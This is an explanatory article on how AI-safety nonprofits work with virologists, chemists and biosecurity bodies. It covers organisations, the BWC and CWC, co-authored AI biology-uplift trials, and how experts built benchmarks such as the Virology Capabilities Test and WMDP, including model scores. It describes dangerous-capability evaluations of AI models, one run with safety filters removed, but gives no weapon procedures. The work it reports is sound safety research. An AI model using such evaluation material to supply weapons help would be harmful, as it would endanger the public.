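# Ties between AI-safety nonprofits and working virologists, chemists and biosecurity practitioners

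## The two communities and what counts as a tie between them

An AI-safety nonprofit is a non-commercial body whose main stated purpose is to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Several include AI help with biological and chemical weapons among those risks. Most people with the extensive knowledge of pathogens, toxins and laboratories needed to judge such a claim work elsewhere, as laboratory scientists, biosecurity practitioners (people whose job is to prevent, detect or respond to the accidental or deliberate spread of disease), or diplomats and lawyers who look after the treaties against these weapons. AI-safety nonprofits therefore write papers with them, buy test questions from them, ask their advice and sometimes hire them. The nonprofits also share donors with biosecurity groups and occasionally attend the same meetings in Geneva. People disagree about how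 significant these contacts are, and much of the disagreement depends on which organisations belong to each community and which contacts count as ties.

### The organisations

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research nonprofit, is a very clear case of an AI-safety organisation. Its *About us* gives its mission as reducing "societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence", and every activity listed there concerns AI: research on dangerous or deceptive behaviour in models, computing power and training for researchers, and advice to policymakers and companies. Pandemics are mentioned once, as a comparison for how seriously the world should take AI. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, has a wider remit. Its *Our mission* gives its aim as steering "transformative technology" in general, and lists its current priorities as advanced AI, militarised AI, nuclear war and new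 social platforms. Bio-risk appears in a second list, with climate change and biodiversity. The institute counts as an AI-safety nonprofit because of its current priorities, though a stricter reader might exclude it.

The Safe AI Forum is an American nonprofit that began as a project inside FAR.AI, an AI-safety research group, and was independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The forum's *Our mission* describes its flagship programme, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), as a series of meetings where scientists from around the world discuss extreme risks from AI.

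Biosecurity nonprofits are concerned first with disease. SecureBio, an American group, wants to delay, detect and defend against catastrophic pandemics, whether natural or caused by people. SecureBio's *Securing the future against catastrophic pandemics* lists projects that include early warning through genetic sequencing, software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, and tests of AI models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), in Washington, runs a biological programme alongside its nuclear work. That programme led to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which NTI launched in 2024 with headquarters in Geneva. NTI's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS)* describes a broad mission for IBBIS but a narrow first task, which is to prevent the misuse of DNA synthesis.

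The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is a university centre with a longer history. Its *Our Work* describes more than 25 years of work on epidemics and disasters, with AI and biotechnology as one topic of many. Its scholars come from medicine, public health, law, economics and national security as well as science, and its *Who We Are* lists the World Health Organization, the US Department of Defense and several other American agencies among its funders and partners. No AI-safety group described above has similar standing with governments on disease.

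The arms-control bodies are mostly older still, and they work on treaties. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) dates from 1966, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of research institutes. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological weapons* traces its research on these weapons back to the institute's beginnings. The consortium dates the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC), in London, to 1986. VERTIC helps governments turn treaty commitments into national law, and its *Building Trust Through Verification* reports that it has also helped prepare people for United Nations missions that investigate the alleged use of biological weapons. Several nongovernmental organisations launched the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network of civil-society groups, in 2003 because they were concerned that governments were failing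 to strengthen the norm against biological weapons. The Geneva Graduate Institute, its former host, describes the network partly in the past tense on its page *BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP)*. However, the network's best-known product, the daily reports from treaty meetings that Richard Guthrie has written since 2006, is still useful, and the project collects them in *Daily Reports from BWC Meetings*.

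Bench virologists and chemists generally don't belong to any of these organisations. They work for universities, companies and government laboratories, so a nonprofit has to reach them individually, by offering a fee, an invitation or a job.

### Why AI-safety groups need these experts

Without outside help, an AI-safety group cannot easily tell whether a chatbot's answers about virology are right, or whether a right answer would bring anyone closer to a weapon. Much of what matters in a laboratory is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into writing. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* notes that the questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for scoring AI models), often rely on such knowledge, and that their answers should not be available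 on the internet. Only someone who has done the laboratory work can write such questions or notice errors in the answer key.

The need has not shrunk as the models have improved. SecureBio, introducing its dashboard of test results, reports that frontier models, the most capable of their day, have surpassed expert baselines, the scores of human specialists on the same tasks. The harder problem is working out what a high score means outside the test. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, their review of the team's year, call the step from benchmark performance to real-world risk an open question. Answering it requires measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it, rather than adding test questions. Measuring uplift takes laboratories and people who know how to run them.

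In March 2024 participants in the Beijing dialogue drew up IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One of its red lines rules out AI systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or to violate the biological or chemical weapons convention. Because this red line refers to two treaties, anyone enforcing it would have to know what violates them. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues with the Pugwash Conference, the Cold War meetings of scientists from rival blocs, and credits Pugwash with influencing both conventions. However, some of the Pugwash physicists had helped build the weapons they were discussing, whereas the AI scientists' first-hand knowledge of AI gives them none of pathogens or nerve agents.

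### The two treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons, and it forbids states to develop, produce, acquire, transfer, keep or stockpile biological and toxin weapons. A 2024 background document by the treaty's small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, also lists use among the prohibited acts. Article I does not mention use, but the 1996 review conference declared it a violation, according to NTI. The secretariat's document counts 187 states parties. Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, bringing the total to 189 according to CBW Events (2025) and 190 according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*.

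The BWC has no inspectors and no organisation to carry it out. CBW Events (2026) acknowledges that people often call the convention weak for this reason, but argues that biological weapons have not spread over the past half-century as many commentators feared. This argument has some force, though nobody knows what states would have done without the treaty. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, member governments hold a three-day Meeting of States Parties in Geneva each year from 2023 to 2026, where they settle the budget and review progress towards universal membership. A working group on strengthening the convention meets separately. Alongside these meetings, organisations hold side events, which are talks or panels outside the official negotiation. NTI (2025) announced two for the working group's August 2025 session, one of them on AI and the life sciences.

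The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997, bans chemical weapons. It differs from the BWC mainly in being backed by an institution, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Member states declare their stocks and relevant chemical plants to the OPCW, whose inspectors check these declarations on site. An AI-safety group can therefore take a question about chemical weapons to a permanent technical staff, while for biological weapons it has to rely on a few officials, a yearly meeting and whichever experts it can persuade to help.

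### Organisations that sit on the boundary

People in the field themselves distinguish between the two communities. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page, about an international panel on AI and the life sciences, lists the "biosecurity and AI safety communities" among the groups the panel's members come from. But some organisations do not fit neatly into either community. A bridging organisation is one that works regularly with both AI-safety groups and biosecurity or arms-control institutions, and through which many of the contacts between them pass.

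RAND is a large American policy institute that studies subjects ranging from schools to nuclear strategy, so it is neither an AI-safety nor a biosecurity nonprofit. But its Meselson Center works on biological threats and emerging technology, and Sella Nevo of the centre is a member of NTI's forum. Such a contact counts as a tie with the centre, since recording it as a tie with RAND would overstate it.

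The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, is hard to classify for a different reason. It works on extreme risks in general, and its *About* gives pandemics and powerful AI equal billing. The job notices in CLTR's *News* show that its AI policy and biosecurity policy units recruit separately, although a call of July 2026 sought contractors for AI, biosecurity and "AI-Bio" work together. At least one person has worked on both subjects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senior AI–Biosecurity Fellow, Centre for Long-Term Resilience* profiles Richard Moulange, a doctoral candidate in biomedical machine learning who gives policy advice on both and once held a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). At CLTR, a tie between the communities can simply be two colleagues in the same office. Such a tie should count for something, but it would be odd to count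 it as an AI-safety group's success in reaching outsiders, so CLTR is best treated as a bridging organisation.

"Non-commercial" in the definition of an AI-safety nonprofit should cover who controls a body as well as its tax status. By that standard, the Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that pays for safety research. It fits the wording of the definition, as a nonprofit with a mandate to advance the science of AI safety and security, but AI companies set it up and are its members. The forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* describes a programme that relies heavily on those companies' biosafety and biosecurity staff, in collaboration with outside scientists. A virologist who advises the forum is therefore indirectly advising the companies whose models are under examination.

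SecureBio, the most important case, is by its stated purpose a biosecurity nonprofit. But Mueller and Donoughe report that its AI team tripled its headcount in 2025, and the work they describe is what people ordinarily mean by AI safety: benchmarks, assessments of models before release, and lists of dangerous topics that developers used to filter training data. Open Philanthropy, a major donor since renamed Coefficient Giving, has filed grants to SecureBio under both fields. It recommended $1,420,937 over three years for research on the risks of advanced biotechnology, a grant that its *SecureBio biosecurity research* lists under biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. It filed another grant, for a project that compares AI models with groups of human experts, under risks from advanced AI.

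The answer to "how deep are the ties?" depends on the label, as the following table shows.

| The fact | If SecureBio is a biosecurity group | If SecureBio is an AI-safety group |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio employs people with a background in virology | No tie at all: a biosecurity group has hired biologists | A strong tie: an AI-safety group has virologists on its payroll |
| SecureBio and CAIS published the Virology Capabilities Test together | Joint work across the two communities | Joint work between two AI-safety groups, with outside virologists as contributors |
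| SecureBio shares a three-year EU contract with the AI-governance groups SaferAI and GovAI | A lasting partnership across the two communities | A lasting partnership inside AI safety |

*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* is the source for the joint publication, and SecureBio is the source for the EU contract. If SecureBio counts as a biosecurity organisation, AI-safety groups have a close and lasting partner in biosecurity and rather little biological knowledge of their own. If it counts as an AI-safety group, they have that knowledge in-house, and most of the apparent partnership disappears because it was never with outsiders. People could therefore agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about whether the ties amount to much. An organisation's stated purpose is the better test, since anyone can look it up and it does not change with each new project. By that test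 SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit, and it is also the most important of the organisations described here in linking the two communities. Any tally in which it figures heavily is still worth doing twice, once under each classification.

### Six kinds of tie

An *author* signs a paper jointly with others and is responsible for its claims. In a paper on AI and disarmament by Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025), Marc-Michael Blum wrote the section on chemical weapons, Filippa Lentzos wrote the section on biological weapons, and three others wrote on military AI. Each is responsible for one part, so the shared publication doesn't show whether the weapons specialists influenced the AI specialists.

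A *paid contributor* supplies a defined piece of work, such as a test question, a review of someone else's question, or an attempt at the test that goes into the expert baseline. Contributors may never learn how the organisation used their work. An *adviser* gives an opinion that the organisation can ignore, unless it has given its advisers a veto. Members of boards and expert forums count as advisers.

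An *employee* is on the payroll. This gives an organisation more of an expert's time than any other arrangement, but a virologist who leaves the lab to join a nonprofit gradually stops being a working virologist, and has a salary to consider when disagreeing with the director.

The remaining kinds of tie are weaker. Two organisations have a *common funder* when the same donor supports both. Coefficient Giving appears on the Johns Hopkins centre's list of funders and partners, and it gave SecureBio's AI team a multi-year grant. This does not show that the two groups talk to each other. A *fellow delegate* is someone who attended the same treaty meeting or side event. A list of participants can show that two people attended, but not that they spoke.

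One relationship can produce several of these ties, so counting ties can overstate the number of separate relationships. For example, Piers Millett directs IBBIS, which NTI founded, and he is also a member of NTI's forum. A diagram would show at least two lines for what is essentially one long-standing connection.

### Judging depth

The depth of a tie is how much say the outside expert has, how often the contact recurs, and whether it would outlast its present funding. Four questions bring this out:

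1. Who sets the research question?
2. Can the expert dissent in public?
3. Does the contact recur?
4. Would the tie survive the loss of its funder?

It matters who sets the question, because an expert who receives a finished one can improve its wording but can't easily object that it is the wrong question.

SecureBio's published rules for assessing AI models give an idea of what a strong position for dissent looks like. SecureBio chooses its own methods, controls the analysis, and publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate. Developers see its public reports in advance and may ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable results. These rules protect SecureBio against AI companies, but they do not establish whether a virologist whom SecureBio pays for a week's work has comparable freedom to disagree with SecureBio.

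Recurrence is the easiest of the four to check. The EU contract runs for three years, whereas a fee for a batch of questions doesn't commit anyone to a second batch. Survival depends on the number of independent funding sources. Mueller and Donoughe mention the Coefficient Giving grant, several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, licence agreements with AI developers, and contracts with American and European public bodies. SecureBio's AI team could probably continue after losing any one of these, but a panel of experts that exists under a single grant could not continue without it.

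The Frontier Model Forum, for example, announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, were funding a laboratory trial to measure uplift. Novices would attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, one group with a leading AI model and the other with only the internet. An independent advisory board of biosafety and national-security experts would review all the results before publication. The tie to judge is between the sponsors and this board. The forum is an industry body by the argument above, but the questions apply to any sponsor.

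According to the forum's description, the board had no part in setting the research question. It becomes involved only once there are results to review, when it is too late to correct the design.

The board's review determines whether and when the results appear, so these advisers have much more power than advisers usually have, but it is a power to withhold. The announcement does not give members a way to disagree publicly with the rest of the board. If the board withheld the findings, outsiders would not learn what the study found or what the experts had disagreed about.

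The forum promised further news of its grants but no further work for the same board, so the contact may not recur.

Without the money for the study, the board would have nothing to review, so the tie would be unlikely to survive the loss of its funders. The members would presumably lose very little, since such specialists tend to have careers elsewhere. Those careers are a large part of what makes them independent, and also why nothing would keep them connected to the sponsors after the review.

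## Studies written jointly by AI-safety groups and life scientists

A shared paper is the easiest tie to check because it is public and dated and names every author. Its authors usually divide the work, but they are all responsible for the paper. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) credits five of its twelve authors with conceiving and designing the study, so objections to the design are best addressed to them. All twelve approved the final text.

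Researchers can write a paper together without committing to a shared policy or to working together again. Luca Righetti, one of the five, works at Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an AI-safety nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Drawing on the study in a post for METR (2026), he says he wants similar trials about every six months and wants AI companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. He presents these as personal views, which his co-authors may not share.

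### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help beginners do real laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks both groups attempted five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using non-pathogenic materials. Participants had goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions or teacher. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

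The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. But the trial was too small for success rates this low. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculate that at the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

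Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that success on a typical task of this kind was about 1.4 times as likely with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This result is suggestive at most, because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and they chose the analysis after seeing the data. The AI group did get further at 21 of the 22 steps that the paper tracks, although *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's shorter summary of the trial, gives the count as 16 of 17. The implications of such partial progress for real danger are disputed.

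Active Site ran the laboratory, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes it as a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, formerly called Panoplia Laboratories. Ten of the trial paper's twelve authors list it as their affiliation, including all eight who collected the data. Four of its staff designed the trial with Righetti, who also helped draft the paper. Through Righetti, METR therefore had a say in the trial's design and the write-up, but the contribution statement does not credit Righetti with collecting or analysing data. The twelfth author, Adam Howes, who lists himself as independent, worked on the analysis and the draft.

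The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the study. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The sponsors and design match the trial that the Frontier Model Forum had announced, but the paper describes a larger role for the advisory board than the announcement did. The board's experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design, so they had a chance to object before the work began. They also authorised publication. But the board was less independent than the announcement suggested, because the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on it.

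Righetti puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and says it needed four people's full attention for over a year. He considers good staff harder to find than money. Few AI-safety groups could run such a trial alone, so a partner with a working laboratory is valuable to them.

### A computer-based study of novices

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also compared novices with and without AI, but on computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks. Ten participants with no scientific background answered many written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had scientific training and some programming experience, mostly took one longer task each and stayed in one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

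Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. They report that novices with AI were "4.16 times more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). Novices with AI also beat the expert baseline on three of the four benchmarks that had one. The exception was a long virology task, on which novices with and without AI scored about the same. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help finding it.

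These results are compatible with those of the laboratory trial, because a person can choose the right answer on a screen and still fail at the lab work. Both studies used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

Of the paper's nineteen authors, seven belong to SecureBio, three are at the University of California, Berkeley, and one is at Oxford. Five are at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, and three more did the work while there. Scale Labs describes the study as its partnership with SecureBio and researchers from the two universities. If SecureBio counts as a biosecurity nonprofit, the study is joint work between a biosecurity group and a company, and no author lists an AI-safety nonprofit as an affiliation. If SecureBio counts as an AI-safety group, the paper has seven AI-safety authors, but it is unclear who the outside life scientists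 are. The title page gives no departments, so the four university authors might be biologists or computer scientists.

Judging by the list in Mueller and Donoughe, at least five of the eight benchmarks are SecureBio's own, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The biologists therefore had a large say in what the study measured. They also had an interest in the result, since SecureBio licenses its tests to AI developers and benefits if people take high scores seriously. As a sensible precaution, Zhang and colleagues withheld the answers to the unpublished tests from the co-authors who collected data from participants, and gave them no results until the collection was complete.

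### Two partnerships between institutions

In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience produced a joint index of AI-enabled biological tools, which are programs built for biological work such as designing proteins, rather than general chatbots. The index rates software and does not test people, so it cannot confirm or contradict either study of novices. Because RAND is a general policy institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a bridging organisation, the index is good evidence that policy work brings AI safety and biosecurity together, but weak evidence that AI-safety groups have worked with people outside their own circle.

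Concordia AI, an AI-safety organisation in Beijing, has worked jointly with Tianjin University's biosafety centre. This collaboration is closer to what people usually mean by a tie between the two communities. The centre has its own field and colleagues, and would presumably continue if donors lost interest in AI. Active Site, which evaluates AI in biology, is less clearly outside the AI-safety community. However, a biosafety centre may employ policy specialists as well as people who handle pathogens, and its name does not show which of them took part.

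The partnership also shows that such ties extend beyond English-speaking groups. A survey starting from the staff pages of American and British nonprofits could easily miss it.

### How to map co-authorship, and where the maps go wrong

With enough papers, one can go beyond single cases and draw a map. Fonseca e Fonseca, Sampaio and colleagues (2016), in *Co-authorship network analysis in health research*, describe the growing use of such maps to assess collaboration and to identify leading scientists and organisations. The procedure is fairly simple:

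1. Choose a set of papers.
2. List the authors, and merge different spellings of the same name.
3. Draw a line between every two people who signed the same paper.
4. Assign each person to a community, usually by the affiliation on the title page.
5. Count how many lines stay within a community and how many cross to another.

A paper with *n* authors produces *n*(*n* − 1)/2 lines, one for each pair of authors. The laboratory trial, with twelve authors, gives 66, and the computer-based study, with nineteen, gives 171. Seven extra authors therefore make the second paper look more than twice as collaborative as the first. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) avoids some of this distortion by fractional counting, which divides the credit for a paper among its contributors.

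No published study appears to have mapped co-authorship between AI-safety groups and biosecurity researchers. The nearest equivalent, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences to see how often AI-safety researchers write with AI-ethics researchers, who study present harms such as bias. It classified authors by the keywords in their papers rather than by employer. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one community, and the most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities.

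Most of the concentration behind the 58% figure comes from the general shape of co-authorship, in which a few prolific people connect everyone, and only a little is specific to safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the community labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 53% of the paths. They nevertheless read the 58% figure as proof that a few brokers hold the fields together. A map of AI safety and biosecurity would need the same shuffling test before anyone drew conclusions from its brokers.

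Roytburg and Miller's method would also need changes before it could find virologists. They excluded preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and Hong and colleagues published their trial in that form. They also excluded policy institutes' reports, such as the RAND Europe index. Their map of authors left out everyone with only one paper in the collection, which reduced it from 20,690 people to 4,564. This rule is reasonable for studying the core of a field, but it would remove a virologist who joins a single AI paper and then returns to the laboratory, and a study of outside ties should count her. Azmi and colleagues, who analysed 608 publications on AI safety, also required at least two papers before an author could appear on their map.

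The choice of organisations also matters. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) draws its AI-safety papers partly from a list of organisations that includes CAIS and METR, but also Anthropic, Google Research, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute. That list may suit a study of the whole field, but it would be misleading in a study of nonprofits, because a biologist's paper with Google staff would count as a tie to AI safety.

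Inconsistent author names can hide connections between research groups. A map in *Laboratory biosafety*, a review of publications from 2000 to 2022, includes a "Kuhn Hens H." in one of its main research teams. He is almost certainly Jens H. Kuhn, who sat on the advisory board of the laboratory trial. A program that matched names exactly would treat the two spellings as different people and miss the connection between established biosafety research and the trial. Author lists can also differ between versions of the same paper. The conference listing for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* shortens Andrew Bo Liu to Andrew Liu and Yannis Yiming He to Yannis He. It also has seventeen authors instead of nineteen, which reduces the number of lines between coauthors from 171 to 136.

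Author affiliations are also an unreliable record of these ties. Many researchers have two employers, or a fellowship alongside a job, and name only one on a given paper. The Centre for the Governance of AI's website includes *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* among its research, but none of the paper's twelve authors gives the centre as an affiliation, so someone who checked only the title page would miss the tie. Counting both of a person's employers can cause the opposite error, making one author look like a partnership between two institutions.

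An affiliation also does not show when a scientist last worked in a laboratory. Mueller and Donoughe describe a SecureBio team drawn from virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy, whose members all sign papers with the same affiliation. Some of the scientists may have left the laboratory years ago, so anyone counting working virologists needs to check their recent publications or ask them.

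### Sorting the authors of one paper

The trial by Hong and colleagues is a good test of the method because its author list is short and it states clearly who did what. The table sorts the twelve authors in three ways. Howes has no institution and is unplaced in all three.

| How the authors are sorted | AI-safety staff | Biosecurity staff | Active bench scientists | Unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
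| By affiliation, with Active Site as a biosecurity group | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| By affiliation, with Active Site as an AI-safety group | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By task, counting Active Site's data gatherers as bench scientists | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

The first sorting counts Active Site as a biosecurity organisation. Ten of the paper's 66 lines then join AI-safety staff to biosecurity staff, and all ten run through one person, Righetti. The second sorting counts Active Site as an AI-safety organisation, so those ten lines become internal to AI safety and the paper contains no tie between the two communities. The second sorting is less natural, because Active Site runs a biology laboratory, but it is not absurd, because Active Site's purpose is to find out what AI does to biological risk.

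The third sorting gives the most support to the idea that AI-safety groups work with practising scientists, but it probably overstates the case. Gathering data in this trial could mean supervising sessions or recording results, neither of which requires a trained virologist. Some of the staff evidently did laboratory work, because Hong and colleagues used staff results to set one of the pass marks. The paper does not identify them, so at most eight of Active Site's data gatherers were bench scientists, and the true number could be much lower. No author lists a university virology department as an affiliation.

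None of the three counts includes the more than fifty people whom Hong and colleagues thank, over four times the number of authors. They include the ten members of the advisory board, staff of SecureBio, RAND and Johns Hopkins University, and employees of six AI companies. Some may have only answered an email, but the board members had to authorise publication before the paper could appear. A co-authorship map would still show no links for the board members and eleven for the most junior author.

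Acknowledgements also connect the two studies of novices, which have no author in common. Jasper Götting, Seth Donoughe and Samira Nedungadi, all of SecureBio, co-authored the computer-based study and helped design or run the laboratory trial. Götting also served on the trial's three-member adjudication committee. Ties of this kind don't appear in author lists, so anyone counting them has to read the acknowledgements by hand and then ask the people involved how much they did.

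## Experts as question writers, test-takers and forecasters

Many of the experts who help AI-safety groups study biological risk are not authors on the resulting paper. They write test questions, take the test to provide a human score for comparison with AI models, or estimate the probability of an epidemic. Other people design the study and draw its conclusions, so these experts are not responsible for the paper's claims. Readers would probably never find out if a virologist who wrote excellent questions for a study thought its conclusion was badly wrong.

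Thanking experts by name does not solve this problem. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* thanks 33 people, including Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, for discussions and interviews, but the list doesn't show whether any of them disagreed with the report.

Authors may also be experts themselves. A trained virologist wrote SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, an insider's account of the Virology Capabilities Test. Unlike the virologists who supplied the questions, this writer had control over the study.

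### How virologists built the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and CAIS published the test in April 2025, with co-authors at the MIT Media Lab and UFABC, a Brazilian university. They wanted to measure how well an AI model can help a researcher whose virology experiment has gone wrong.

SecureBio recruited virologists by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, where it could explain the project more easily. Contributors needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and had nearly six on average. The requirement is a sensible way to find people who regularly troubleshoot experiments, though it admits doctoral students as well as heads of laboratories.

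Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question double-blind. SecureBio then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It had also excluded general methods of molecular and cell biology, and a small part of virology that it considered too hazardous. The final set had 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

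Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, and Laura Hiscott give a different number in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), where they write that 57 virologists helped develop the test. The two figures may count contributors at different stages, such as everyone who submitted a question and only those whose questions were kept, but neither account explains the difference.

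Virologists also provided the expert baseline. SecureBio gave each test-taker questions from their self-reported specialties, except any they had written or reviewed. According to Zhang and colleagues, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

### What the scores measure

The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, the best of the models tested, scored 43.8% on the whole test. It also beat 94% of the virologists when SecureBio compared it with each of them on the same questions. Some older models had already beaten the median virologist. The first was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before the result was published.

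The strict scoring explains much of the specialists' low average of 22.1%. Each question has between four and ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one. On a question with seven statements, someone with an 80% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others, would have about a 21% chance of full credit (0.8^7). With an 89% chance on each statement, that rises to about 44%. These numbers are only illustrative, because judgements about a single experiment are not independent, but they show that o3 could have doubled the specialists' score with a much smaller advantage on each statement.

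Each answer in the key represents the consensus of a few virologists, so a high score shows that a model agrees with a small panel. SecureBio was surprised at how often individual experts missed this consensus, and suggests that models do better because their training data contain so much of what experts collectively believe. It also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. The test alone cannot show whether the models or the virologists were wrong, and such disagreements will matter more as models improve.

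The baseline also leaves out the help virologists get from colleagues. SecureBio's writer remembers taking images and notes to several colleagues during a PhD, because each had experience with a different technique. The virologists who took the test could not do this, so their scores measure how well specialists do alone in half an hour or less. That is a useful comparison, but it probably underestimates what a good laboratory can do.

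### Later models and a revised test

SecureBio has since revised the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new model from the American developer Reflection AI, reports results on a July 2026 version with 279 questions. That is 43 fewer than before, but the number of questions without an image rose from 101 to 107, so SecureBio must have added or changed some questions as well as deleting others.

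Reflection AI gave those 107 questions to thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for human experts on the same type of question. Its score is not directly comparable with o3's 43.8%, because o3 took the whole older test, including its images. Still, the best model's lead over the experts was about 22 percentage points in 2025 and about 35 in 2026. The 2026 result is also more worrying for anyone who hopes to restrict access, because a company can add filters to a model it hosts but cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

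SecureBio used similar methods for its private Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Biosecurity experts chose pathogens that someone might use in a weapon, and subject-matter experts wrote and checked 100 questions about laboratory work with them. Biosecurity practitioners therefore had some influence over the test's scope, whereas contributors to the virology test mainly influenced its questions. A third test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, covers more routine laboratory knowledge.

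The table compares results on the three tests. The scores for people come from Zhang and colleagues, and those for open-weight models come from Reflection AI.

| Test | Experts without AI | Novices with AI, 2025 | Best open-weight model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.2% | 27.7% | 56.4% (revised test, text only) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0% | 41.3% | 61.0% |
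| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.5% | 25.3% | 59.3% |

Novices with only the internet scored 5.1% on the virology test and 10.4% on the pathogen test, so AI made a very large difference. However, o3, one of the models the novices could use, had scored 43.8% on the virology test by itself. Novices with AI would probably have done better by accepting its answers. A model's own score is therefore a poor guide to what a person will achieve with it, even when the task is only to answer questions on a screen.

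The expert baselines are becoming less informative. All thirteen open-weight models beat the experts on the pathogen test, and the weakest scored 48.3%, so the human score no longer helps to tell the models apart. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai says many biology tests are nearly saturated, leaving models little room to improve. He adds that the virology test covers only a single question and answer, while a real user could ask follow-up questions. He thinks measuring abilities beyond those of human experts will require new tools.

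For World-Class Biology, another SecureBio test, experts wrote a scoring guide for each of 96 open-ended questions, listing the points a good answer should include and the scientific errors to look for. The experts did not see the answers, which Reflection AI had three AI models grade by majority vote using the guides. All three graders also took the test, which is a weakness, although a detailed guide leaves them less room to favour their own answers.

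### WMDP, an earlier test with a wider scope

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had already collected expert questions on a larger scale for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop, or roughly $50 a question. On its page about the benchmark, CAIS describes the contributors as a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners that it and Scale AI brought together.

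The project's researchers began with a threat model for each field, describing how someone might cause serious harm and what that person would need to know. Experts then wrote questions based on these models. The questions covered information that leads up to dangerous knowledge, resembles it or forms one part of it, because a public test based directly on dangerous knowledge would be a guide to it. The researchers also removed sensitive material and anything subject to export controls. A later public version has 3,668 questions.

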